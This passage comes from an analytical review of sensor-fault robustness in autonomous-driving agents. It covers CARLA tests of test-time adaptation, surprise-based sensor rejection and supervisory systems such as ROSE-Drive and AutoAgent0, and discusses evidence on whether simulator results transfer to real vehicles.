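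The position check is necessary because a network can become more confident and still be wrong. If it gives a 50% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, the entropy is 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 whether that probability rises to 90% or drops to 10%.

The study tested five agents on the ten Dev10 routes with Gaussian noise at severity 5 of 5. The driving scores and route counts below compare each noisy agent with its adapted version:

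| Agent | Noisy | Adapted | Share of loss recovered | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 50.0 | 59.3 | 40% | 2 → 2 | 7 → 4 |
| SimLingo | 68.6 | 74.2 | 28% | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| DriveTransformer | 38.7 | 43.7 | 30% | 3 → 3 | 7 → 7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 11% | 1 → 1 | 8 → 8 |
| TCP-traj | 52.1 | 56.0 | 160% | 2 → 3 | 7 → 6 |

All five scores rose, by an average of 5.7 points. Successful drives rose from 12 to 15 out of 50, compared with 22 with clean images. TCP-traj's 160% recovery means little, because noise had lowered its score by only 2.4 points. SparseDriveV2 had lost 42 points and recovered fewer than 5.

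If adaptation had no effect, there would still be about a 3% chance that all five scores rose. But where several configurations existed, the study reports the one with the best adapted score. If it chose the better of two for every agent, that chance would be about 13%. The result is encouraging, but it needs to be repeated on more routes with the configuration fixed in advance.

The open-loop evidence covers more models and faults, but it may overstate how well the method works. In nuScenes, a human drove the car, so the measured position shows where a competent driver went. In CARLA, the agent drives the car, so if noise makes it plan a path into the kerb and it follows that path, the predicted and measured positions match and the position error is close to zero.

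With strong noise on nuScenes, adaptation recovered an average of 36% of the path accuracy that six models had lost. The average drops to 25% without CoIRL-AD, which recovered 95% but whose error had grown by only 2 centimetres. On clean recordings, adaptation reduced path errors by about 2%, so it appears safe to leave on when the camera works, at least in open loop.

Adaptation depends on an accurate position. In tests that combined motion blur with errors in measured position and heading, UniAD recovered between 58% and 72% of its lost path accuracy when the position errors were about a metre or less. It recovered 4% at 2 metres and 5 degrees, and nothing at 4 metres and 10 degrees. Adaptation also takes time. In a test with UniAD and two other models, it brought no recovery during the first five frames of each scene. If a camera fails just before a bend, the car may therefore crash before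 the network has adapted.

The extra computation took between 8 and 47 milliseconds per frame, depending on the model. A car at 10 metres per second travels up to half a metre in that time.

### Rejecting surprising data

Instead of learning to use damaged data, an agent can ignore them. Zollicoffer and colleagues identify bad data by how much they contradict the agent's expectations. DreamerV3 keeps a summary of the past, h. Before using the current sensor data x, it predicts a probability p for each possible internal description z of the scene. After using the data, it has a revised probability q. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

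surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

Suppose there are only two descriptions, "road clear" and "road blocked", and the agent expects them with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The surprise is 0.04 if new data change these to 80% and 20%, and 2.0 if glare changes them to 5% and 95%.

With several sensors, the method calculates the surprise from each alone. It then blanks the most surprising sensor, then the two most surprising, and so on, and the agent drives with whichever combination gives the least surprise. Seven sensors require 14 calculations, whereas trying every combination would require 128. In the tests, the shortcut usually performed almost as well as the full search. The agent needs dropout training first, because a blank sensor would otherwise be surprising.

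The CARLA tests covered a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. The researchers applied Gaussian noise, glare, random brightness and contrast changes, or delay to between zero and five sensors, always leaving at least one intact. This gave 72 settings, and each method ran for about 15,000 simulation steps in each. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's reward often fell to zero or below, while the agent with surprise-based selection kept the highest reward, which usually declined only slightly. The results appear only as charts, and the rewards can't be converted into driving scores.

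The sensors also made the task easier than it would be on a real road. The agent had a front camera, a lidar, a collision detector and four overhead views rendered by the simulator. One of these views showed everything the simulator could display, including other vehicles and traffic signals. If that view stayed intact, the agent still had nearly perfect information after rejecting the other sensors.

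A more basic problem is that real dangers are also surprising. When a child runs into the road, the camera and lidar data differ from the agent's prediction, just as they would during a fault. One of the four views from above shows only the route points, so it would not show the child and might give the least surprise. The method could then reject the sensors that had detected the child. Zollicoffer and colleagues let a user mark some sensors as compulsory, which would prevent this but would also force the agent to use those sensors when they fail.

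With a single sensor, the agent has nothing to switch to. In that case the method compares each image with the agent's own reconstruction of it:

M = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the observed value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed value and N is the number of values. If M is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent ignores the image and continues from its own prediction. Once it accepts an image again, it realigns its summary of the past with that image.

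On the four-lane road, this version scored higher than the ordinary agent, a noise filter and another robust world model under all five kinds of corruption. Corrupting more frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly, plausibly because each rejected frame lengthens the time the agent drives on prediction alone. The researchers suggest using this time for a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over.

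They also tried surprise as the rule for rejecting single images. With 75% of frames corrupted, the average reward ranged from 72 to 276 across the five faults. The trained classifier did far better on Gaussian noise (572 against 242), which it had been trained on, but far worse on the three faults on which it failed. With 87.5% of frames corrupted, the surprise rule's average ranged from −18 to 258. Runs varied by as much as ±333 points, so small differences between faults mean little.

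### ROSE-Drive: new skills for an existing agent

A supervisor leaves the agent's network unchanged and intervenes in its driving. *ROSE-Drive* adds one to several agents, chiefly AutoMoT, which combines vision, language and driving in one model. Its main steps are:

1. A perception network taken from TransFuser++ locates road users, obstacles and free road.
2. Every quarter of a simulated second, the supervisor asks a vision-language model of about two billion parameters to suggest tasks, such as passing an obstacle.
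3. A program called a skill calculates a suitable path or speed from the measured positions.
4. The supervisor combines the outputs. During a merge, for example, AutoMoT may steer while a skill controls the speed. A safety filter can still brake.
5. After a merge or crossing, AutoMoT drives on trial for up to two seconds, and the skill can take over again if the car fails to make progress without good reason.

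On Fail2Drive, ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's driving score from 74.8 to 87.4, averaged over familiar and altered scenes. On the altered scenes alone, the success rate rose from 55% to 87%.

The developers had worked on some of these routes. They let AI coding agents study records of failed drives and rewrite the skills and the rules for combining them. ROSE-Drive's network weights stayed fixed, so this was not the training on altered scenes that Fail2Drive forbids, but revising a program after watching it fail on the test serves much the same purpose. The study therefore separates the routes used in development from those held out:

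| Benchmark | Routes | AutoMoT alone | With ROSE-Drive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive 0.0.3, development | 82 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 21.1 |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.3, held out | 138 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 0.3 |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.4, development | 60 | 76.8 | 95.6 | 18.9 |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.4, held out | 160 | 87.2 | 98.4 | 11.3 |
| Fail2Drive, development | 68 | 65.6 | 79.0 | 13.4 |
| Fail2Drive, held out | 132 | 79.5 | 91.8 | 12.3 |

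On the older Bench2Drive version, nearly all of the gain came from development routes. AutoMoT already drove the held-out routes almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement. On Fail2Drive, the gain was about the same on development and held-out routes, which is good evidence that ROSE-Drive had not simply memorised individual routes.

But a held-out route can still contain a familiar kind of scene. Fail2Drive has only 17 classes of altered scene, and a rule written after a failure at one blocked road may work at all the others. It is stricter to test the version of ROSE-Drive that existed before any revision on Fail2Drive. That version scored 81.3, so about half of the 12.6-point gain came before the developers had used the benchmark. The success rate rose from 64% to 82% before the revisions and reached 89% after them.

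The developers also reserved the Longest6 routes for testing. On these routes, three successive versions of ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's score from 25 to 36, then 44, then 52, and SimLingo's from 22 to 36, then 39, then 47. These overall gains are much larger than the usual variation between evaluations. Part of SimLingo's gain may come from the lidar that ROSE-Drive's perception network adds.

Braking alone contributed little. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, AutoMoT successfully completed 39 on its own, 41 with the extra perception and safety filter, and 60 with the full system. AutoMoT drove 18 of these routes poorly, so the totals exaggerate the usual benefit, but they show that most of the improvement came from the skills.

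ROSE-Drive needed no new output from the driving model at 71% of steps on Longest6. This reduced AutoMoT's median computing time per step from 171 to 107 milliseconds. But the slowest tenth of steps took at least 340 milliseconds, up from 180, mostly because of the vision-language model. The agent would respond later to a danger that appears during one of those steps.

### AutoAgent0: a general AI model as supervisor

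The supervisor in *AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves ordinary driving to the agent and calls a general AI model only when it rejects all of the agent's plans. A separate perception network first lists the objects around the car. A program then gives each plan a score:

score = C × R × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the plan leads to an early collision and 1 otherwise. R is 1 if the plan ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the hard shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the car would come too close to a pedestrian. T is 1 if the car has enough time to avoid a collision, E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the car ends near the middle of a lane. The supervisor accepts scores of at least 0.43 if the route also passes further checks.

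A plan that makes full progress but leaves too little time before a possible collision with a vehicle scores 7/12, or 0.58, so it can pass. The plan scores zero if the possible collision is with a pedestrian.

If every plan fails, the AI model (Claude Opus 5 by default) receives the front-camera image and chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or using the next lane to get around an obstacle. The program calculates possible paths for that manoeuvre and checks them. If none passes, the program sends the reasons to the model, which can try again. If no path passes within three calls to the model, the car brakes.

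The study added these parts one after another to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive:

| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With plan checks, braking if all plans fail | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object information | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With manoeuvres chosen by the AI model | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

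Checking plans prevented most collisions, but the car then often stopped and failed to finish. The AI model helped it get moving again but led to almost three times as many collisions as braking. The model accounts for only 4 of the 13.5 points gained. Choosing manoeuvres at random scored 74.0, slightly worse than braking.

Simpler supervisors also tended to stop too much. SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 64% of 160 routes. It succeeded on 56% with a safe-distance braking rule and on 46% with a monitor that slowed the car when the agent was uncertain. AutoAgent0 succeeded on 84%.

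AutoAgent0 also had some preparation for the benchmark. Its developers compared six acceptance thresholds on 34 Fail2Drive routes, two from each class. With the threshold they chose, 0.43, it succeeded on one more route than with 0.40 and two more than with 0.45, so tuning the threshold probably had little effect on the main result. The added detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles may matter more. The developers trained them on 4,351 labelled frames from CARLA, and the study doesn't measure how much the detectors contributed. If those frames contained objects like Fail2Drive's, the test was more familiar to the supervisor than to the agent.

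The better evidence of transfer comes from NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark on which AutoAgent0 ran without the added detectors. SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 49% to 64% there, compared with 63% to 83% on Fail2Drive, but the ride became less comfortable.

The supervisors AutoAgent0 and ROSE-Drive both improved BridgeDrive, the only agent tested with both. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's altered scenes rose from 75% to 85% with AutoAgent0 and to 94% with ROSE-Drive. The comparison is biased towards ROSE-Drive because its developers had revised its skills on the benchmark.

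AutoAgent0's main drawback is its slow response. The AI model typically took 4.2 seconds to return a manoeuvre, and CARLA paused during that time. A real car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 42 metres in that time. The scores therefore do not show that AutoAgent0 could respond to a sudden danger in real time, a limitation acknowledged in the study. It could still be useful for a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle, where a delay of a few seconds matters less.

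### Would a supervisor catch a sensor fault?

Neither team reports a test with an injected sensor fault. Fail2Drive's "Robustness" category tests whether an agent ignores irrelevant objects. AutoAgent0's driving score rose by only 4.3 points in that category, and its success rate did not change.

A supervisor is probably less likely to help the more features it shares with the agent. In *ROSE-Drive*, AutoMoT and its supervisor use the same TransFuser++ camera and lidar features. If mud on the lens hides a cyclist in those features, AutoMoT may plan a path through the cyclist and the supervisor may judge the path clear. ROSE-Drive labels its observations as usable, outdated or inconsistent, which could expose a late image or conflicting detections, but an image that looks clear and is missing the cyclist might still be labelled usable.

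*AutoAgent0* has a better chance of improving robustness when it supervises SparseDriveV2, which drives with six cameras. The supervisor has its own camera, two lidars and four radars, so a fault in one of the agent's cameras would not affect them. Heavy fog or a power failure could still affect both sets of sensors.

The supervisor's perception limits the agent even when the sensors work properly. AutoAgent0's success rate rose from 83% to 90% when it received the true positions of objects. A fault in the supervisor's lidar would probably widen that gap, and could also make the supervisor reject good plans and stop the car for obstacles that don't exist.

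## Do results from CARLA hold for real and deployed vehicles?

Very few studies, if any, have directly tested whether CARLA results on sensor faults hold for real vehicles by running the same agent with the same fault in CARLA and then on a real car. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that little work has tested computer-generated corruptions on real cars in closed loop. Most of the evidence comes from related experiments: CARLA-trained agents on real roads without injected faults, model cars with a digital twin in another simulator, and a real car with injected faults but no simulator.

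These experiments bear on three separate claims:

- A failure in the simulator also occurs on the road.
- The ranking carries over, so the worst fault or the best agent in the simulator is also the worst or the best in reality.
- A remedy that helps in the simulator also helps on the road.

A simulator can rank faults correctly by how often they cause crashes even if its crash rates don't match those on real roads. Suppose blur causes a crash on 40% of simulated drives and 10% of real ones, while noise causes a crash on 20% and 5%. Blur is the more dangerous fault in both settings, although the rates differ. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their Fail2Drive results transfer directly to real roads, but they regard tests like theirs as a necessary first step.

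### CARLA-trained agents on real roads

Early attempts to transfer agents from CARLA to real vehicles went badly when a network drove directly from the camera image. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018) tested several such networks on a physical vehicle. The best had a success rate of 27%, which the study attributes to chance and to sunny weather like that in the training data. A system worked better when a separate perception network, trained on real street images, processed the camera image before the driving network.

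Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, also used a perception network trained partly on real images. They trained ten types of agent in CARLA and tested them on a full-size car in more than 400 drives. The nine real routes totalled about 2.5 kilometres, and the car drove at 15 to 30 km/h. The agents only steered, while a standard controller held the speed. A safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky, and each agent's score was the share of the distance driven without intervention.

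Among the agents that drove reasonably well, simulation scores predicted road scores poorly. This suggests that small leads in CARLA, such as the three points that separate TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD on Bench2Drive, are weak evidence of which agent would drive better on a road. The comparison left out the weak agents, so CARLA scores could still separate good agents from hopeless ones. The road results were also noisy, and the real streets had traffic, which the training simulation lacked.

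One failure in simulation happened again on a real car. Osiński and colleagues rewarded their agents for following straight lines between checkpoints, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb. They noticed the mistake only when the real car also drove over the kerb.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a CARLA-trained agent to a full-size Ford van without training it on real roads. In CARLA, the agent had learned from a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. On the van, software has to build this map from a single camera image. A segmentation network labels the pixels, and a projection that treats the road as flat places them on the map. Another module converts the agent's output, a curvature and a speed, into commands for the particular vehicle. The van drove through scenarios with a car ahead, an obstacle and a stop sign. Huang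 and colleagues present these drives as a proof of concept.

They had rehearsed the move inside CARLA, on ten routes in Town 2:

| Version tested in CARLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect map, original control | 57% |
| Perfect map, new control | 37% |
| Map from one camera, new control, retrained | 27% |
| Map from one camera, original control, not retrained | 20% |

The agent lost about half its success rate before it processed any real photographs. With 30 drives per version, this loss of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it is probably real. The gain from 20% to 27% is a difference of two drives and could easily be chance. Of the retrained agent's 22 failed drives, 13 ended at a red light and 9 in a collision.

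### The same fault on a model car and its digital twin

The closest thing to a comparison of the same faults on real and simulated vehicles uses a 1:16-scale car. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the car, driven around an 11-metre indoor track, with a digital twin in a simulator built on the Unity game engine. Three lane-keeping networks each drove one lap on the track and one in the simulator for every combination of 19 image corruptions and five severity levels, giving 285 pairs of laps.

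Each lap received a severity score from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track for good near the start. The simulated and real cars received the same score in 58% of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. Of 86 tests without a failure in simulation, 25 failed on the real car.

Whether the ranking of faults carried over depends on how one counts. Stocco and colleagues name weather as the main reason for leaving the track in simulation and blur as the main reason in reality. But they tested five kinds of blur and only four kinds of weather, so blur had more chances to fail. Dividing their counts by the number of laps gives a different picture:

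| Corruption class | Left the track for good, simulation | Left the track for good, real car |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 83% | 82% |
| Noise | 65% | 68% |
| Blur | 48% | 76% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 47% | 80% |
| Lower resolution | 13% | 18% |

Weather did the most harm in both the simulator and the real world, and lower resolution did the least. The order in between changed because blur and lighting did much less harm in the simulator than in the real world. The three networks ranked in the same order by average severity in both settings, though this would happen by chance one time in six.

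Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and real worlds, so some of the differences may come from the training rather than the simulator. They also tested each setting only once, at 5 km/h and without traffic.

A sensible use for an imperfect simulator is choosing which tests to run on a real car. One study ran each network several times on the same simulated image with random neurons switched off and measured how much the steering angle varied. About half of the 86 tests had above-median variation in simulation, and these included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. Running only these tests on the car saves about 13 hours of physical testing but misses the other four failures.

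A later experiment shows that a simulator can err in both directions. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a similar model car with a camera network and a modular stack based on lidar. They compared ordinary driving with full simulation and with two mixtures. In one mixture, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, it drove on real sensor data into which the software had inserted virtual objects. The table gives the number of failed runs:

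| Test | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar stack, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced camera-network failures that did not occur in reality, and it missed real failures in the other two tests. The sensor data seem to be the main cause of these mismatches. When the researchers gave the lidar stack the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The camera network had learned from real images, which may explain why it failed on simulated ones even when the real car was moving.

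*COLA* (2023), a study of delays in self-driving software, supports a more optimistic view of simulation. It cites an earlier comparison in which 62% of unsafe simulated behaviours led to real crashes and 93% of safe ones were also safe in reality. On those figures, a failure in simulation is a useful but far from certain warning of a real crash. The other 7% of behaviours that were safe in simulation proved unsafe in reality, compared with 29% in the tests by Stocco and colleagues. These two rates come from different cars and scenes, and both depend on how hard the chosen tests were, so neither is a general error rate for simulators.

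In the Apollo tests described earlier, a real car repeated 60% to 92% of the simulated failures. The tests left out cases that had gone well in simulation, so these results can be compared only with the 62% figure.

### Seventy-two corruptions and a real Volkswagen

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, who work in Munich, injected faults into a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They took 72 corruptions, most of them from existing libraries, 41 for cameras at five severity levels and 31 for lidar at three. The tests had three stages:

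1. **Recordings.** The researchers altered 128 seconds of recorded driving, with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and compared the software's output with its output on the unaltered data.
2. **The car's computers.** They replayed recordings on the car's own hardware and timed each corruption. It had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per point cloud.
3. **The moving car.** They altered live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. They began with the strongest level and tried weaker ones after a failure.

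The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly in the lane. Two systems took turns driving it. One was a small network that computes a steering angle from a single camera image, and the other was Autoware Mini, a modular stack that groups lidar points into obstacles and plans a path around them.

For the camera network, the error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). Corruptions with larger errors did tend to cause more failures, but there were striking exceptions:

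| Camera corruption | Average squared steering error on recordings | On the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at the strongest level |
| Equalised brightness | 0.65 | Finished at the strongest level, with very jerky steering |
| Glass-like blur | 0.23 | Steered too sharply at levels 3, 4 and 5 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.10 | Steered too sharply at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Hit an obstacle at level 5, after 96% of the route |

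A car can drive worse even when its average squared steering error is smaller. If the steering angle is wrong by 10 degrees to the left in one image and 10 degrees to the right in the next, the average squared error is 100, but the car goes roughly straight. A constant error of 3 degrees gives an average squared error of only 9, but it takes the car out of its lane.

The five worst combinations of corruption and level on the recordings did not overlap with the five worst on the street, but this is weaker evidence than the correlation. The researchers seem to have driven most combinations only once, so the failure rate of each is either 0 or 100%. More than 30 camera combinations failed and tied for worst, so the choice of five for the street list is largely arbitrary and could easily miss the five worst on the recordings.

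Lidar recordings were even less informative about driving failures. The share of detections lost had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate (95% interval 0.16 to 0.61), and only two of the five worst combinations were the same by both measures. Randomly removing points preserved 74% of the original detections on average, and the car finished at the strongest level. Removing whole laser beams preserved 75%, but the car collided at two of the three levels. With impulse noise, the stack kept 96% of its detections and still failed at every level.

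The cause may be the timing of missed detections. Even in the worst successful runs, the stack detected 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres, but it briefly lost some vehicles before detecting them again. A planner that loses an obstacle for a few frames may start to steer towards it, and one that keeps losing it may never settle on a path. In either case, the detection rate averaged over all frames hardly changes.

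This experiment compares results on recordings with results from a moving car, so it doesn't measure how well CARLA predicts failures on a road. A closed-loop simulator might have predicted them better than the recordings did, because it would have included the effect of one steering error on the next image. The study also used only one street, one car and a very simple camera network, and its tests included no planned moving traffic. Its results are good evidence that recorded data can be misleading, but only indirect evidence about TransFuser++ or SimLingo.

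### Do the remedies carry over?

Training on corrupted images has the best support on real vehicles. In the last part of the Munich study, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco made one randomly corrupted copy of each training image, kept the clean images as well and retrained the camera network. They then drove both versions along the full street in real adverse conditions, without any computed corruption:

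| Condition | Retrained network finished | Original network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In adverse conditions, the retrained network finished 12 of 12 drives and the original finished 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In normal conditions, the retrained network stayed slightly closer to its reference path and steered more smoothly than the original.

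The original network had coped with computed raindrops at the strongest level, but real drops on the windscreen ended all three of its drives after 35% to 61% of the route. The computed drops were evidently too mild or simply different, although the real drives also took place on another day and on a longer stretch of road. Anyone relying on the computed test would have judged the original network safe in this condition. Training on the whole collection of corruptions, realistic or not, still solved the problem, so a corruption can be useful for training even if it is a poor test of a fault.

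Some of the gain may come from having more training data, since adding the corrupted copies doubled it. Retraining a network on the same number of extra clean images would show how much the corruptions themselves contributed. Both networks also trained on the street where the test took place, so the result doesn't show that the remedy works in unfamiliar places.

The road tests by Osiński and colleagues are consistent with this. Their standard training varied the weather, the rendering quality and the camera image, with added noise, blur and changes in brightness. An agent trained with less of this variation learned faster in CARLA, but it did worse in a new simulated town with new weather and was the worst of the ten agents tested on the road. In this case, only the CARLA test under unfamiliar conditions indicated that the agent would drive poorly on the road.

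In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020), two driving networks for a small robot did equally well in simulation, so a clean simulator run could not have revealed the difference that appeared on the real track. The network trained with random variation drove almost as well there as in the simulator, while the other was noticeably worse.

Varying the training conditions does not always help agents drive real vehicles. The 2018 networks that drove straight from colour images mostly failed on the physical vehicle, even after training with heavily altered images. Osiński and colleagues also trained agents with random changes to the car's steering response, delay and speed, and those agents did poorly on the road. The researchers suspect that the random changes did not match the real car.

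None of these road tests covers the other remedies that raised scores in CARLA, such as adapting the network during the drive, rejecting surprising sensor data or adding a supervisor. There is no comparable evidence yet that the benefits of those remedies carry over to real vehicles.

### A large driving model on real recordings

The networks in these road tests are small by current standards. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language driving model with 10 billion parameters, on recordings of 1,996 real driving scenes. The model plans a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason for it, such as slowing down for a braking car. The researchers applied eight corruptions to all camera views. Six of them are listed here:

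| Corruption | Average path error | Plans changed by more than 5 m, all points combined | Explanations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| 60% darker | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| 60% brighter | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

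Even the strongest noise raised the average error by only 15%. For comparison, a forecast that continues straight at the current speed is off by 6.32 metres. However, the average error doesn't reflect large changes in individual plans, since a new plan may be about as far from the recorded path as the old one but on the other side.

The column for changed plans needs care. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. By their definition, however, the deviation combines all 64 points:

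deviation = √(Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ′‖²)

Here pᵢ is a point of the clean plan and pᵢ′ is the same point of the plan made with corrupted images. If every point moves by the same distance s, the deviation is √64 × s = 8s, so a shift of only 0.63 metres reaches the threshold. The other figures support this reading, because two plans with average errors of 2.00 and 2.30 metres can be at most 4.3 metres apart on average, while the reported deviations under the strongest noise average roughly 16 metres. A shift of 0.63 metres can matter next to a parked car, but it is too small to be a lane change.

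The model also draws its answers partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, which makes the results repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change the model's answer. Rerunning the clean images with new seeds would show how often the plan changes without any fault.

Changes in the explanation were a useful warning sign. The combined deviation averaged 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. With the mildest noise, a changed explanation flagged 79% of the plans above the threshold, with false alarms on 4% of the rest. With the strongest noise, it flagged 63%, with false alarms on 27% of the rest. A car on the road can't use this signal directly, because it has no clean copy of the image to compare with. The wording itself gave no warning, as the model's output described the lane ahead as clear in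 equally confident terms for clean and corrupted images.

Filtering the images before the model received them brought no significant benefit. Six standard filters reduced the average deviation, about 22 metres, by at most 0.7 metres. The filters seemed to help the worst cases and harm the mild ones, but part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, because cases chosen for being extreme tend to look less extreme when measured again.

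The tests show that a large model can be vulnerable to simple image corruptions even when it uses real camera images. They can't show how often the model would crash, because they were all open-loop. Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per plan on the test hardware. Priyadershi and Frtunikj name closed-loop tests in a simulator such as CARLA as the next step.

### Where the gap comes from

Rendered images differ from photographs in ways that are easy to overlook. CARLA's Towns 1 and 2 have only double-line road markings. When Osiński and colleagues showed their first agents real footage, the agents did not respond to single lines. New maps with single lines fixed this. Corruption tests in those two towns would not have exposed the weakness, because the towns lacked single lines, which are a normal part of real roads.

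Better maps and more natural traffic can close part of the gap. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 real Beijing intersections in CARLA and recreated 800 traffic scenes recorded there by roadside cameras. These cameras also capture road users that other vehicles would hide from a car's own cameras. When the researchers removed those hidden road users, the driving score of one agent, VAD, rose from 62.3 to 65.9, although other agents' scores changed less or fell slightly. The images still come from CARLA's renderer, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. The other vehicles also follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so none will swerve to avoid the agent if a blurred camera makes it brake late.

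With lidar, the difficulty also applies to faults that researchers inject into real data. The Munich team had three models for adding fog to point clouds. The two elaborate models took about half a second per point cloud, too long for a moving car, so the street tests used the third, a simple exponential thinning of the points. On recordings, the elaborate models preserved 95% and 88% of the detections on average, and the simple one only 77%. On the street, the car failed at every level of the simple fog. Nobody matched the levels of the three models to a visibility in metres, so the failures may reflect the formula more than the effects of real fog.

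Another cause is that real faults persist from frame to frame, which matters most for agents that combine several images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they corrupted each frame independently. Averaging n frames with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so four frames halve it. A scratch stays in the same place in every frame, so averaging does not remove it. A test with fresh noise in each frame can therefore make such an agent look more robust than it would be with a damaged lens.

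Simulated vehicles also respond differently from real ones. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco built a digital twin of a model car, and it travelled 30% further than the real car under the same throttle commands. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns, perhaps because it had been calibrated on right turns. These errors are specific to one model car, but every simulated car has some errors.

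A slippery road combined with a sensor fault can determine whether a car stops in time. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, a car decelerating at 8 metres per second squared stops in 6.3 metres, while one decelerating at 5 needs 10 metres. If rain both delays the detection of a pedestrian and makes the road slippery, a CARLA test with default settings includes the delay but not the extra 3.7 metres of braking distance.

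Of these causes, perception seems to matter most, at least in the tests with the model car. That is a problem for fault tests, because they alter sensor data.

### What this means for deployed fleets

A commercial self-driving car differs from a CARLA agent in its sensors, software, training data and safety systems. TransFuser++ failed to stop for a painted wall and ROSE-Drive scored highly, but neither result is evidence of whether a robotaxi would hit such a wall.

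Accident records alone can't show whether CARLA results hold for deployed vehicles. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco point out that studies of deployed cars rely on failures that happened to occur, such as the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, rather than on controlled changes. After a crash in fog, there is no matching drive past the same pedestrian at the same speed in clear air, so investigators have to work out from logs whether the crash would have happened without the fog. Calculating the risk of a crash in fog also requires knowing how many kilometres the fleet drove in fog, not just how many crashes occurred.

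Standards and industry practice treat simulation as one part of the evidence. Stocco and colleagues report that standards from ISO, the international standards body, and documents from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, call for field tests as well as simulation. Manufacturers usually test in simulation first, then on closed tracks, then on public roads. Priyadershi and Frtunikj refer to ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any defect, such as when a system works as designed but its camera can't see well enough in fog. The standard ties the assessment to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. If that domain excludes dense fog, the relevant test is whether the car recognises the fog and stops driving itself in time. CARLA's driving score doesn't measure this, and it may penalise a car that pulls over and leaves its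 route unfinished.

CARLA can still provide evidence about a particular vehicle if the developer tests that vehicle's own software. *COLA* ran industrial self-driving software in CARLA together with the computing hardware meant for the car, and fed it simulated sensor data. A developer could simulate a frozen camera or a silent lidar in this setup, repeat a sample of the tests on a closed track and report how often the outcomes agree. The sample would have to include drives that went well in simulation, since any failures the simulator missed would be among them.
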